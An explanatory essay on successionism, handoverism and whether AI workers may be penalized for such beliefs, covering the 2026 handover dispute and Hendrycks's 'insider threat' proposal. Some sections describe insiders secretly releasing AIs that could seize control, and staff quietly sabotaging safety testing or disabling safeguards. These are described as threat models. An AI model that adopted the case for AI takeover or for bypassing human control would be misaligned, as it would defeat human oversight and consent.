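# Whether it is legitimate to penalize technologists for believing that AI should replace humanity

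## What are the beliefs at issue, and who has been penalized for them?

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should succeed humans as the ruling or only intelligent beings, even if this causes human extinction. It is a minority view among the people who build AI, but its reported adherents include a co-founder of Google and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The view drew wider attention in 2025 and 2026, as many people inside the leading AI companies came to think that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at most intellectual work, was close.

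At least one person has been penalized for voicing such ideas. Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, lost his job in 2025 after posting about them online. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay about the moral views of people at AI companies that AI Frontiers published in September 2026, called one family of these beliefs an "insider threat". In security work, the phrase means the risk that someone with authorized access will use it against the purposes for which they received it.

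Whether an employer or a government may penalize someone for a belief about AI replacing humanity depends a good deal on which belief the person holds. A penalty here means any disadvantage that others impose on someone because of a belief, such as dismissal, refusal to hire, removal from a role, a legal ban or organized shunning. Public debate has often treated five different positions as one, and some participants hold more than one of them.

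### Five beliefs

The most explicit successionists want AI to take humanity's place and would consider the change an improvement. The most famous is Larry Page, the Google co-founder, though the evidence comes from other people's memory of a conversation. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who took Page's words from *Life 3.0*, a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. In Tegmark's account, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" and thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. The sources disagree on the date. The extracts place the conversation in 2017, while Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015. The earlier date is probably right, since Tegmark's book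 came out in 2017.

Guillaume Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, usually gets the same label. He is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to maximize intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive. This is less specific than Page's statement, because leaving the human form behind could mean either replacing humans or changing them. Verdon's advice to follow the "will of the universe" does not clarify which he means.

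Other people don't wish for replacement but would accept it if the successors were better. The clearest example is Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner, whom Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." Someone could agree with that conditional statement and still believe that humans are not holding the universe back.

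But Sutton has also made unconditional statements. AI Frontiers quotes him as predicting that "succession to AI is inevitable" and advising that "we should not resist succession". Anyone trying to decide what he believes has to choose which statement to give the most weight, or conclude that he holds a mixture of views.

A third position is to expect AI to replace humanity, which a person can do while hating the idea. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" among people in AI that machines are bound to take over from humans in steering society. He said they hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said he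 despises this consensus. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at one of the big AI companies who closely resembles the people Ball described. He expected a superintelligent AI to end up ruling humanity and could see no other outcome. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

In practice, the belief that AI will replace humanity is hard to separate from the wish that it would. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, argues that AI risk is painful to think about and that ideologies presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve the pain. If that is right, much the same psychological reasons can lead one person to believe that replacement is inevitable and another to believe that it will be wonderful. Believing that replacement is inevitable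 is still a different belief, because it makes a claim about the future without recommending anything.

The man Teslo met predicted that AI would rule and humans would survive. People who think this might be good for humans hold handoverism, the view that humans would be best served by putting well-aligned AI (AI whose goals fit the interests of the people it serves) in positions of control. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished this from successionism in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, and Parekh (2026) summarizes the distinction in *AI*, a newsletter post on the controversy. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if that tramples human interests, which Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Under handoverism, humans still put their own interests first and give AI control because they expect to do better that way. Alexander finds this plausible.

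Alexander sketches several arrangements and seems to favour one he calls "God". Teslo quotes him as saying that, if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo objects that nobody knows how people could satisfy themselves of this, and she questions what democracy would mean afterwards. These are objections to his plan and don't show that he wants humans gone.

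Total utilitarianism is the most general of the five, and it is much older than the argument about AI. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever enjoys it. Nothing in that definition mentions AI or extinction. The trouble starts with a few added premises, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose there is a fixed stock of resources *R*. Humans turn each unit of it into an amount of wellbeing *h*, and AIs turn each unit into a larger amount *a*. If humans receive a share *s* of the resources, then

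total wellbeing = *R* × (*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *a*).

Because *a* is larger than *h*, the total rises as *s* falls and is highest when humans get nothing. Philosophers had already imagined such a creature, the "utility monster", which converts resources into pleasure so efficiently that it ought to receive everything.

That result depends on four assumptions: AIs can feel, they get more wellbeing from a unit of resources than humans do, they compete with humans for the same limited resources, and only total wellbeing matters, so that the rights of people already alive and promises made to them have no weight of their own. A total utilitarian accepts the last assumption by definition but can reject any of the others. AI Frontiers concedes that there is no conclusive proof that AIs can feel.

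The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked through a version of this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They call the efficient AI a "super-beneficiary" and write that in the long run "total well-being would be much greater" in a world populated by such minds than in one populated by life as we know it. The paper makes this comparison without recommending that the machines get everything, and it describes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. In the formula above, this sets *s* at 0.0001, and the loss compared with the maximum is *s* × (1 − *h*/*a*), which is always less than 0.01%. So even someone who cares only about total well-being could keep humanity going and lose almost none of it.

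AI Frontiers treats how small that share is as proof of where utilitarian priorities lie. It argues that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs "would almost certainly choose AIs". The formula does favor AIs if no compromise is available. But it doesn't show what real people would do, and the essay grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians it has in mind would endorse human extinction.

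Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term hides a larger group. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want some posthuman species to take over from the biological one, provided that it is an extension of themselves, for instance through uploading their minds to computers. A survey that asked only about AI would miss these people, even though they would accept the end of *Homo sapiens*.

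### How common the beliefs are

Nobody has a proper count. The two sets of numbers in circulation are personal impressions, and they measure different things.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should embrace this and go extinct, as most species do. He estimates that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better off without us. AI Frontiers reports both figures and treats the first group as accelerationists and the second as utilitarians. The second label fits poorly, because one can think AI will be morally better than humans without holding that only total wellbeing counts, and many utilitarians would reject the view Critch describes. The two groups may overlap, so the figures can't simply be added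 to get 15%.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Parekh explains that Teslo based the figure on conversations she had in her first weeks in San Francisco. Her "some version" includes both people who welcome a benevolent superintelligence and people who are resigned to one because they fear something worse. By 5 December 2026, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, was citing Teslo for the claim that 30 to 40% of the community "supports" handover. That wording omits her qualification and would count the resigned people as supporters.

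Neither number is good evidence of how many people want humanity replaced. Teslo does not think successionism is common, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often talk this way at dinners and parties. He said that few really believe it, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier does not distinguish between what people say at dinner and what they would build into a product, and the two may differ.

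### Michael Druggan and Elon Musk

Druggan's is the clearest case of someone losing a job over these ideas. In 2025, while working at xAI, he used X, Musk's social network, to post opinions that AI Frontiers describes as accelerationist. Shortly afterwards he announced on X that he no longer worked for the company because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy".

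Druggan attributes his departure to his posts, so by his account he lost the job over something he said in public, not a belief he kept private. His sentence leaves unclear whether xAI dismissed him or pressed him to resign, who made the decision, and whether he had broken a company rule. He may also be wrong about his employer's motives, since people who lose jobs do not always learn the real reason. Nothing in AI Frontiers' account suggests that he misused his access or did his work badly.

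The same essay offers a commercial explanation for the episode, arguing that AI companies know employees who voice such views are a public relations risk and may cut ties with them. This is a critic's inference, not a statement from xAI. A company that lets someone go because customers are upset has not judged whether he can be trusted with powerful AI, as it would have if it had let him go for fear of what he might do with the technology.

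Musk's own position has since changed. According to Teslo, he first took an interest in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, opens with an August 2014 post in which Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something greater. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main operating system. Davis rather likes the idea of humans as a bootloader and proposes that making our successors may be humanity's purpose.

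By October 2026 Musk was using the bootloader image differently. He wrote that superintelligence going on to reach other stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a recasting of his old warning and noted that he still had concerns about AI safety. Teslo takes the post to mean that he has made peace with the possibility of succession, while Parekh classes him as "resigned". But the post is compatible with humans surviving and even flourishing on Earth while machines travel outward, so it does not justify calling Musk a successionist.

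Still, it looks odd that Druggan lost his job at Musk's company over posts about AI philosophy when, about a year later, Musk posted a line that many readers took as approval of something similar. The two men may well have meant different things. Musk also ran his own company, so unlike Druggan he had no employer who could let him go.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the argument moved from individual employees to whole companies. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism". He told his followers that many in the AI community believe humanity should, or inevitably will, hand control to AI, without distinguishing between those two beliefs. Two days later OpenAI published an essay version of Ball's Harvard lecture, Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.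 Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, disavowed the consensus Ball had described.

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that it was common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to think people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). People familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills of a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also cited an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Much of the evidence about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concerned particular tasks, such as his statement that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not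 to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its story.

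The rivals did have something to gain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. On 30 November, he and his colleague Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which made human control OpenAI's core belief.

Outside observers disagreed about what Amodei thinks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public and doubted that the old slide had gone through full corporate approval. Williams did not believe the denial, and argued that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from blunter statements by other Anthropic leaders. Amodei has published long essays and given many interviews on the subject. If careful readers still disagree about whether he holds the belief, it will be harder to tell whether an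 engineer who has written only a few posts about it does.

### Who imposes penalties, and how heavy they are

Amodei faced bad publicity, but nobody fined him or removed him from his post. Bad publicity is a penalty, though a very different one from losing a job. Penalties for belief vary by who imposes them and how much the person loses.

| Who imposes it | Lighter forms | Heavier forms | Example |
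|---|---|---|---|
| The public, including peers and the press | Criticism, ridicule | Organized shunning, boycotts | The criticism of Amodei in November 2026 |
| An employer | A reprimand, a move to less sensitive work | Refusal to hire, dismissal | Druggan's departure from xAI in 2025 |
| The state | Official condemnation | Exclusion from certain jobs, a legal ban | So far a proposal, in AI Frontiers |

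Criticism is the mildest penalty, if it counts as one at all. When Teslo calls the handoverist utopia closer to a dystopia, she is answering an argument, and Alexander loses nothing except perhaps some readers. Attacking the person is different. One Slashdot commenter, writing under extracts from the *Wall Street Journal*, called people like Sutton "traitors to their own species". A single insult like this is trivial, but a few thousand of them, or an agreement among conference organizers to stop inviting someone, would amount to shunning.

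Employers can impose heavier penalties. The mildest serious one is disqualification, which means keeping a person out of a particular role because of doubts about how they would perform it, without punishing them further. An AI company might bar a successionist from the team that decides when a new model is safe to release, but let him work on its billing software at the same salary. Dismissal takes away the salary too, and if it makes the news, future employers may know about it. Druggan says he lost his job. Whether the law protects someone in his position depends on where he works and who employs him.

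Only the state can bar people from an entire occupation by law. It can also take milder steps that affect people through their employers, such as refusing a security clearance or attaching conditions to a contract. AI Frontiers calls on the US government to "block the influence" of utilitarians inside AI companies once machines can do more of the research. That phrase could cover anything from rules about what values a model learns to a ban on hiring utilitarians.

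The severity of a penalty also depends on how many opportunities it removes. Someone rejected by one AI company can apply to others. But only a few companies build the most capable systems, and if all of them refused to hire successionists, a successionist who wanted to work on those systems would be shut out about as thoroughly as by a legal ban.

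## Why might the belief make someone unfit to control dangerous technology?

An employer who turns someone away because of an opinion owes some account of why the opinion matters to the job. For beliefs about AI replacing humanity, the usual account is the fitness argument, which holds that a belief may count against someone when it bears on how that person would use dangerous power. Its steps are:

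1. Some jobs in AI development leave the holder with choices that no rulebook can settle in advance.
2. Other people cannot fully observe how the holder makes those choices.
3. A bad enough choice could do irreversible harm, and the harm would fall on everyone.
4. A person who does not count human extinction as a great loss lacks a motive that everyone else relies on.
5. So whoever fills the job may take that belief into account.

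The conclusion allows an employer to weigh the belief along with everything else it knows about a candidate. At most, it supports disqualifying someone from the job in question, not dismissing them from the company.

### Discretion, observation and harm

Some jobs at AI companies involve discretion. Someone has to decide whether a test result is worrying enough to delay a release, and someone has to write down how a model should behave when its instructions conflict. A company can reduce any one person's discretion by requiring two signatures or giving the decision to a committee, but then the committee's members have it. Most employees have far less discretion, so the argument applies to fairly few roles.

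It is harder to say how much a person in one of those roles could hide. A company can log who copies a model's files but not how hard a safety researcher looked for a flaw, and a researcher who deliberately stopped a day early would leave no sign of it. Governments see even less. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants them to see much more, through reports on how much of the development process the companies have automated.

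But an employer would find a researcher's beliefs at least as hard to observe as her conduct at work. A rule against successionists would mostly catch those who state their views openly, like Druggan, since anyone planning to misuse their access would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Having a second researcher repeat the first one's tests would guard better against misuse, and it would also catch people who are careless or corrupt.

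The claim about harm depends on how dangerous the technology is. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects that picture in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. If he is right, successionists at AI companies have no means of ending humanity, and their opinion about it hardly matters. Newport's position has become harder to hold as AI has produced major results in mathematics. The fitness argument also doesn't need certainty, because a modest chance of extinction is enough to make people careful about whom they put in charge.

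An employer has to ask how much the belief raises the risk compared with the next candidate for the job. The size of the possible harm doesn't answer that question, because every candidate poses some risk of causing it. A one-in-a-million chance of causing everyone's death amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, which sounds like ample reason to exclude someone. But nobody's chance is exactly zero, since people go into debt, give in to blackmail or have breakdowns.

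### The missing motive

Everything then hangs on what difference the belief makes to a decision. Suppose someone must decide whether to release a model that would bring a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and suppose she counts the loss of humanity as *L*. If she simply weighs costs against benefits, she will release it whenever *p* is below *B*/*L*. A colleague agrees with her about *B* and *L*, but thinks that in a fraction *q* of the cases where humans die out, AIs of equal value will take their place. For him the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, so he will accept any risk below

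*B* / ((1 − *q*) × *L*).

With *q* at 0.9, he accepts ten times the risk she does. He need not be malicious or want anyone dead. If he expects the successors to be much better than humans, he may see extinction as a gain, and then no level of risk would deter him.

Under the formula, the belief makes no difference if he thinks that an AI capable of killing everyone would be worthless in itself, because *q* is then zero and he is exactly as careful as she is. He could even be more careful. A total utilitarian counts everyone who might ever live, which could make *L* a thousand times larger for him than for a colleague who thinks mainly about people alive today. Even with *q* at 0.9, he would then accept only a hundredth of the risk she accepts. An interviewer who knew only that a candidate was a total utilitarian couldn't tell whether the candidate would be reckless or unusually cautious.

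People also have motives that the formula leaves out. A man who thinks humans are dispensable may still love his children, keep his promises and want to stay out of prison. The fitness argument is only that he lacks one motive, which would matter most if the others failed.

It is unclear how much safeguards depend on that motive, since plenty of people who dread extinction are building the technology they think might cause it. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Someone in Hubinger's position may well believe that he lowers the risk by staying, but the industry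 as a whole continues to take a risk that many of its members consider appalling.

Greed and competition explain much of this recklessness. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent opponents of building superintelligence, gives examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Presumably nobody at Boeing thought these deaths would be good, so a belief of that kind isn't needed to explain what the managers did.

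According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers keep going because they think someone else will build the technology if they don't, and because they want to make "tons of money". He added that some people also want to see AI replace humanity. If that is the right order of importance, an employer who screened for successionism and ignored recklessness would be screening for the wrong thing.

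Evidence that a product will kill everyone gives a greedy executive a reason to stop, because he wants to be alive to spend the money, but it may give a committed successionist no reason at all. An employer can also screen for more than one trait. These points keep the belief relevant, but they don't make it the most important trait to look for, and how well it predicts conduct is an empirical question.

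### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians

The fullest current version of the fitness argument is *Suicidal Compassion*, the September 2026 AI Frontiers essay in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote of an "insider threat". He mainly targets total utilitarians, whom he considers more dangerous than accelerationists such as Verdon, even though accelerationists sound more callous.

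He gives two reasons. First, utilitarian thinking seems to him more common among the leaders of AI companies. Second, it can look like kindness because it is about wellbeing, so employees can promote it openly without causing a scandal, while accelerationists put people off and have learned to keep quiet.

Neither reason is strong. For the first, he relies partly on Critch's guesses, which are about AI professionals in general, not their leaders. He also cites personal connections, including a shared house and two marriages (one since ended), between senior people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. These connections show that the people knew each other socially, which is weak evidence of what any of them thinks about extinction. The second reason is plausible if the worry is that utilitarian ideas will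 spread. But if the worry is about insiders, openness should count in the utilitarians' favor, because colleagues can argue with a view they have heard and monitor the person who holds it.

Hendrycks describes a scenario that shows why he calls the influence an insider threat. The public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians inside a company think this is a terrible mistake because it could permanently shut out an enormous amount of AI wellbeing, an outcome they call "lock-in". So they are tempted to release AIs that share their values and could take control. They don't want humans to die out, but nobody can guarantee that humans would survive, and they decide the risk is worth taking.

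This fits the ordinary meaning of an insider threat, since the employees would be using access they were given for one purpose to defeat that purpose. Hendrycks (2026) had already raised the same possibility in *Eigenism*, a philosophical paper from June, along with a more passive one in which utilitarians stand by while economic pressure erodes human influence. Standing by would be much harder to call a betrayal, since most people do the same when economic pressure changes things.

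The scenario is coherent, but there is little evidence that anyone would carry it out. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". Adelstein's proposal is closer to handoverism than to successionism, and arguing for a handover in public is very different from carrying one out in secret. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Davidson has also warned about human misuse of power in an interview titled *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

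### What Hendrycks asks government to do

Hendrycks makes the proposal in only a few sentences of the AI Frontiers essay. He says that government should not allow extreme beliefs to guide AI development, particularly those that recommend human extinction. When AI research and development is "more fully automatable", he writes, "it may make good sense" for the US government to block the influence of utilitarian insider threats within AI companies. Until then, he suggests aligning AIs with commonsense morality.

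He ties the timing to the companies' need for talent. They now depend on skilled people, some of whom are utilitarians. Once machines can do more of the work, the companies will be able to manage without these people, and government will have its opportunity. That moment may be near. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company says Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September and was speeding up development of the next model. But writing code is only part of research, and "more fully" doesn't set a threshold that anyone could check.

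The timing is a problem for Hendrycks's argument. If utilitarians are a severe threat, waiting until AI can automate research leaves them in place while people decide what values AIs will have. By the time government stepped in, the AIs doing the research might already have learned the values chosen in that period. Hendrycks could answer that acting sooner would lose too many talented people, but he would then be accepting some risk of extinction in exchange for other benefits, which is the kind of calculation he objects to when utilitarians make it.

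He says almost nothing about how this would work. He doesn't explain who would count as a utilitarian, how officials would identify them, whether they would lose their jobs or only certain duties, or how they could appeal. It is also unclear whether the government could lawfully do any of this. Some of it might be unnecessary. If the danger is that AIs will learn utilitarian values, the government could set standards for how finished models behave and test the models against them, whatever the programmers believed. Nothing in the essay rules out this milder reading, and the advice about commonsense morality fits it well, but the phrase "insider threats" suggests that he is concerned with the people themselves.

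### Holding people to conclusions they reject

Effective altruists discussed the essay on their forum, in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The original poster thought Hendrycks had at least stereotyped the movement fairly, by explaining exactly which of its ideas worried him, and said members needed to be ready with an answer. The poster later added that they did not agree with the essay's conclusions.

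One commenter objected that the essay makes effective altruists sound happy for humans to go extinct if happy AIs replace them, when the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". The commenter added that a utilitarian might want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing, may have lives with more suffering than pleasure, or may fail to create a flourishing future. Each of these is a reason to think that *q* in the formula above is low.

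Hendrycks had already partly conceded the point, while insisting that people can pose a threat without endorsing extinction. He could reply to the commenter that each of these reasons depends on facts that might change. If researchers inside a company found convincing evidence that their models feel intense pleasure, they would learn this before the public did, and a utilitarian among them might lose his main reason for siding with humans just when he had the most power. Someone who values human survival for its own sake would still have a reason to side with humans.

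Few people accept every implication of a moral theory they hold, though the worry is fair about those who do. A utilitarian may be unsure that utilitarianism is true, or may treat a conclusion like "replace humanity" as proof that the reasoning has gone wrong. Penalizing her for that conclusion attributes to her a belief she has considered and rejected. Christians and libertarians would not want critics to infer their opinions from their doctrines either. An employer with doubts could ask her what she would do if the theory conflicted with human survival. She might lie, as anyone might, but her answer would be better evidence than the fact that she is a utilitarian.

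A second forum member argued that even a successionist should want to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and would not maximize anyone's wellbeing, including its own. If so, successionists and everyone else want the same safety research. Another member doubted this, since an AI told to maximize its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humans in the process. Both could be right about different systems. Successionists share everyone else's interest in safety research until an AI seems likely to flourish but not to spare humans, and after that they have no reason to keep helping.

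### Does the argument prove too much?

Many people rank something above the survival of humanity. Some moral philosophers think it wrong to torture an innocent child even to save the world. Some religious believers put obedience to God above any earthly outcome, and some look forward to the end of the world. If ranking something above human survival makes a person unfit, AI companies would have to reject a good share of the public as well as successionists.

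If the test looks for signs of comfort with a posthuman future, it would also catch some of the people trying hardest to stop superintelligence. According to Arc, Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, but they think that creating a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable and that more intelligent posthuman descendants might find a way to build it.

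Hendrycks's own theory, Eigenism, might not pass either. It tells each agent to weight every being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the agent, then add up the results. It also divides the credit for any shared trait among everyone who has it, so exact copies count for very little. Adelstein's reply, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, argues that killing 10 billion happy people without replacing them could therefore be morally neutral if copies of them existed elsewhere. Hendrycks presumably would not approve of this, but if critics may judge utilitarians by the worst implication of their theory, Adelstein may judge him the same way.

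One way to defend the fitness argument is to narrow it to beliefs that would give their holder a reason, in a situation the job is likely to produce, to cause the disaster the job exists to prevent. Someone who refuses to torture a child to save the world will probably never face that choice at an AI company. A believer in the Last Judgment doesn't usually think that releasing a language model will bring it on. A safety researcher doesn't have to deal with copies of the Earth. But some of these companies may build a powerful AI that might flourish after humans are gone.

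The narrower test gets most of the comparisons right, but it no longer catches everyone who accepts a particular moral theory, and it requires someone to find out what an individual would do in a fairly specific case. An examiner would have plenty to ask a person like Page, if Tegmark remembers his words correctly, but little to ask a total utilitarian who doubts that AIs can feel. Hendrycks wants to block the influence of a whole school of thought, which this version of the argument doesn't justify.

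### What the public has agreed to

Another argument is that people who make decisions for everyone need the authority to do so, and the public has never agreed to be governed by people who would accept its replacement. AI Frontiers calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide AI. Teslo raises a similar objection to handover, asking where the consent of most of humanity comes in. This argument doesn't depend on predicting misconduct, because even an honest successionist would lack the authority to choose humanity's successor.

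In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intensely than any human, though a utilitarian adding up pleasure may have to approve the sale. His reason is that public office is a fiduciary role, so officials must act for the people who entrusted them with it, not for whoever would benefit most. One can accept this without accepting the rest of his theory. Lawyers and trustees have the same kind of duty, and a trustee who thought that strangers deserved the money more than the beneficiaries should let someone else manage it. The example applies to AI companies only if their leaders also hold their power on the public's behalf.

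The public hasn't consented to executives who lack this belief either. A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, complains that a handful of men are deploying immensely powerful systems without a referendum. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of building it "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres compares them to a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that his new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres says the police would arrest him. They wouldn't first ask whether he thought the deaths would be for the best. Torres's complaint is about what the companies do, so it applies equally to a chief executive who cares about humanity.

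The belief is a further reason to consider a leader unfit only when he has to act on the public's behalf. A chief executive who loves humanity may lack the public's permission, but he is at least trying to serve the people affected. One who would accept their replacement also has a conflict of interest. He can reduce that conflict by promising to respect their decision, as Amodei did in a post that Castro quotes, which says society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". People then have to decide whether to believe him, and some, like Williams, do not.

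Majorities can also be wrong. A commenter in the effective altruism thread pointed out that impartial concern for wellbeing would have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they would have disliked as much as Hendrycks dislikes his. A society that barred everyone with unpopular moral views from power would have barred the abolitionists. But abolitionists mostly sought to persuade their fellow citizens and change the law, and a successionist who does the same is in the same position. One who helps build the successor before others have agreed takes away their chance to refuse, and if humans die out, nobody will be left to reverse the decision.

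The argument from consent is much stronger against leaders than against junior staff. A chief executive sets the company's direction, speaks to governments on its behalf and can decide how much danger the rest of the world has to live with. That is a kind of governing, so the public can reasonably ask what the executive wants. A junior engineer has no such power, since her manager can overrule her, and the public doesn't expect a say in who debugs the training code. Leaders have also usually written or said enough for others to judge their views without interrogating them.

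The fitness argument singles out different people, because it depends on access. A junior engineer who could copy a dangerous model or switch off a safeguard unnoticed might be a greater risk than a board member who sees only presentations. If her employer reassigns her to reduce that risk, it should base the decision on what her access lets her do, and it should consider removing that access from everyone who doesn't need it.

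Penalties are likely to fall on the people the consent argument applies to least. A company can dismiss an engineer quickly. A board may be able to remove a chief executive, if it wants to and he doesn't control the votes. An owner who controls his company outright answers only to customers, investors and the state.

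## What is wrong with penalizing a belief?

Even if a belief makes someone riskier to employ, there may be good reasons not to penalize them for it. Most of the classic reasons come from arguments about religion. European states once fined, jailed and executed people over doctrine, and many of the officials responsible thought heresy could send its followers to hell for ever. So early defenders of toleration already faced opponents who thought the stakes could hardly be higher.

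### What force can do to a mind

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that a ruler can take away someone's property, freedom or life, but that this won't change what the person thinks is true, because believing something "does not depend upon our will". At most, he argued, threats can make people lie about what they believe, which adds another wrong to whatever was wrong before.

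Successionists don't seem able to change their belief at will. If someone offered Richard Sutton a million dollars to believe by tomorrow that human DNA is sacred, he could say he believed it, but he couldn't make himself believe it. A company that threatened to fire successionists would teach them to stop mentioning their opinion, and its managers would then know less about the people they had put in charge.

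But Locke was answering rulers who wanted to save souls, which requires a sincere change of mind. An AI company can keep a successionist off the team that decides when to release a model without changing his mind at all. Nor does it help him much that he can't choose his beliefs. People don't choose to have poor eyesight either, but airlines still require pilots to see well. An involuntary belief is a bad reason to blame someone, but the fitness argument doesn't depend on blame.

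Locke may also have underrated force. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought that enough legal or social pressure will usually stop an opinion from spreading, whether it is true or false. He pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down every time. Threats affect which books people read and which arguments they hear, and after a generation or so that changes what people believe. If Mill is right, penalties might well reduce the number of successionists in AI, so it matters what everyone else would lose.

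### What everyone else loses

Mill argues that penalizing an opinion mainly harms those who disagree with it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of their own view that comes from defending it.

Even if successionists are wrong, people who want humanity to survive need to explain why, and "because we're human" is a weak reply to someone who asks why a machine with feelings should matter less. Mill imagined replacing the existing population with automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He wrote that this would be "a considerable loss", even though he thought the people of his day were poor specimens of what humans could become. He believed people grow by making their own choices, while a machine does exactly the work its makers set for it. A successionist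 could agree about those automatons and reply that the AI he has in mind would make its own choices too. Answering him takes a further argument, and fewer people will work on one if they can lose a job for raising the question.

Successionists might also be partly right. Perhaps some AIs will have feelings that matter morally, though this would not justify replacing anyone. A society that had made the subject disreputable would probably be slow to find out, and the AIs would suffer as a result.

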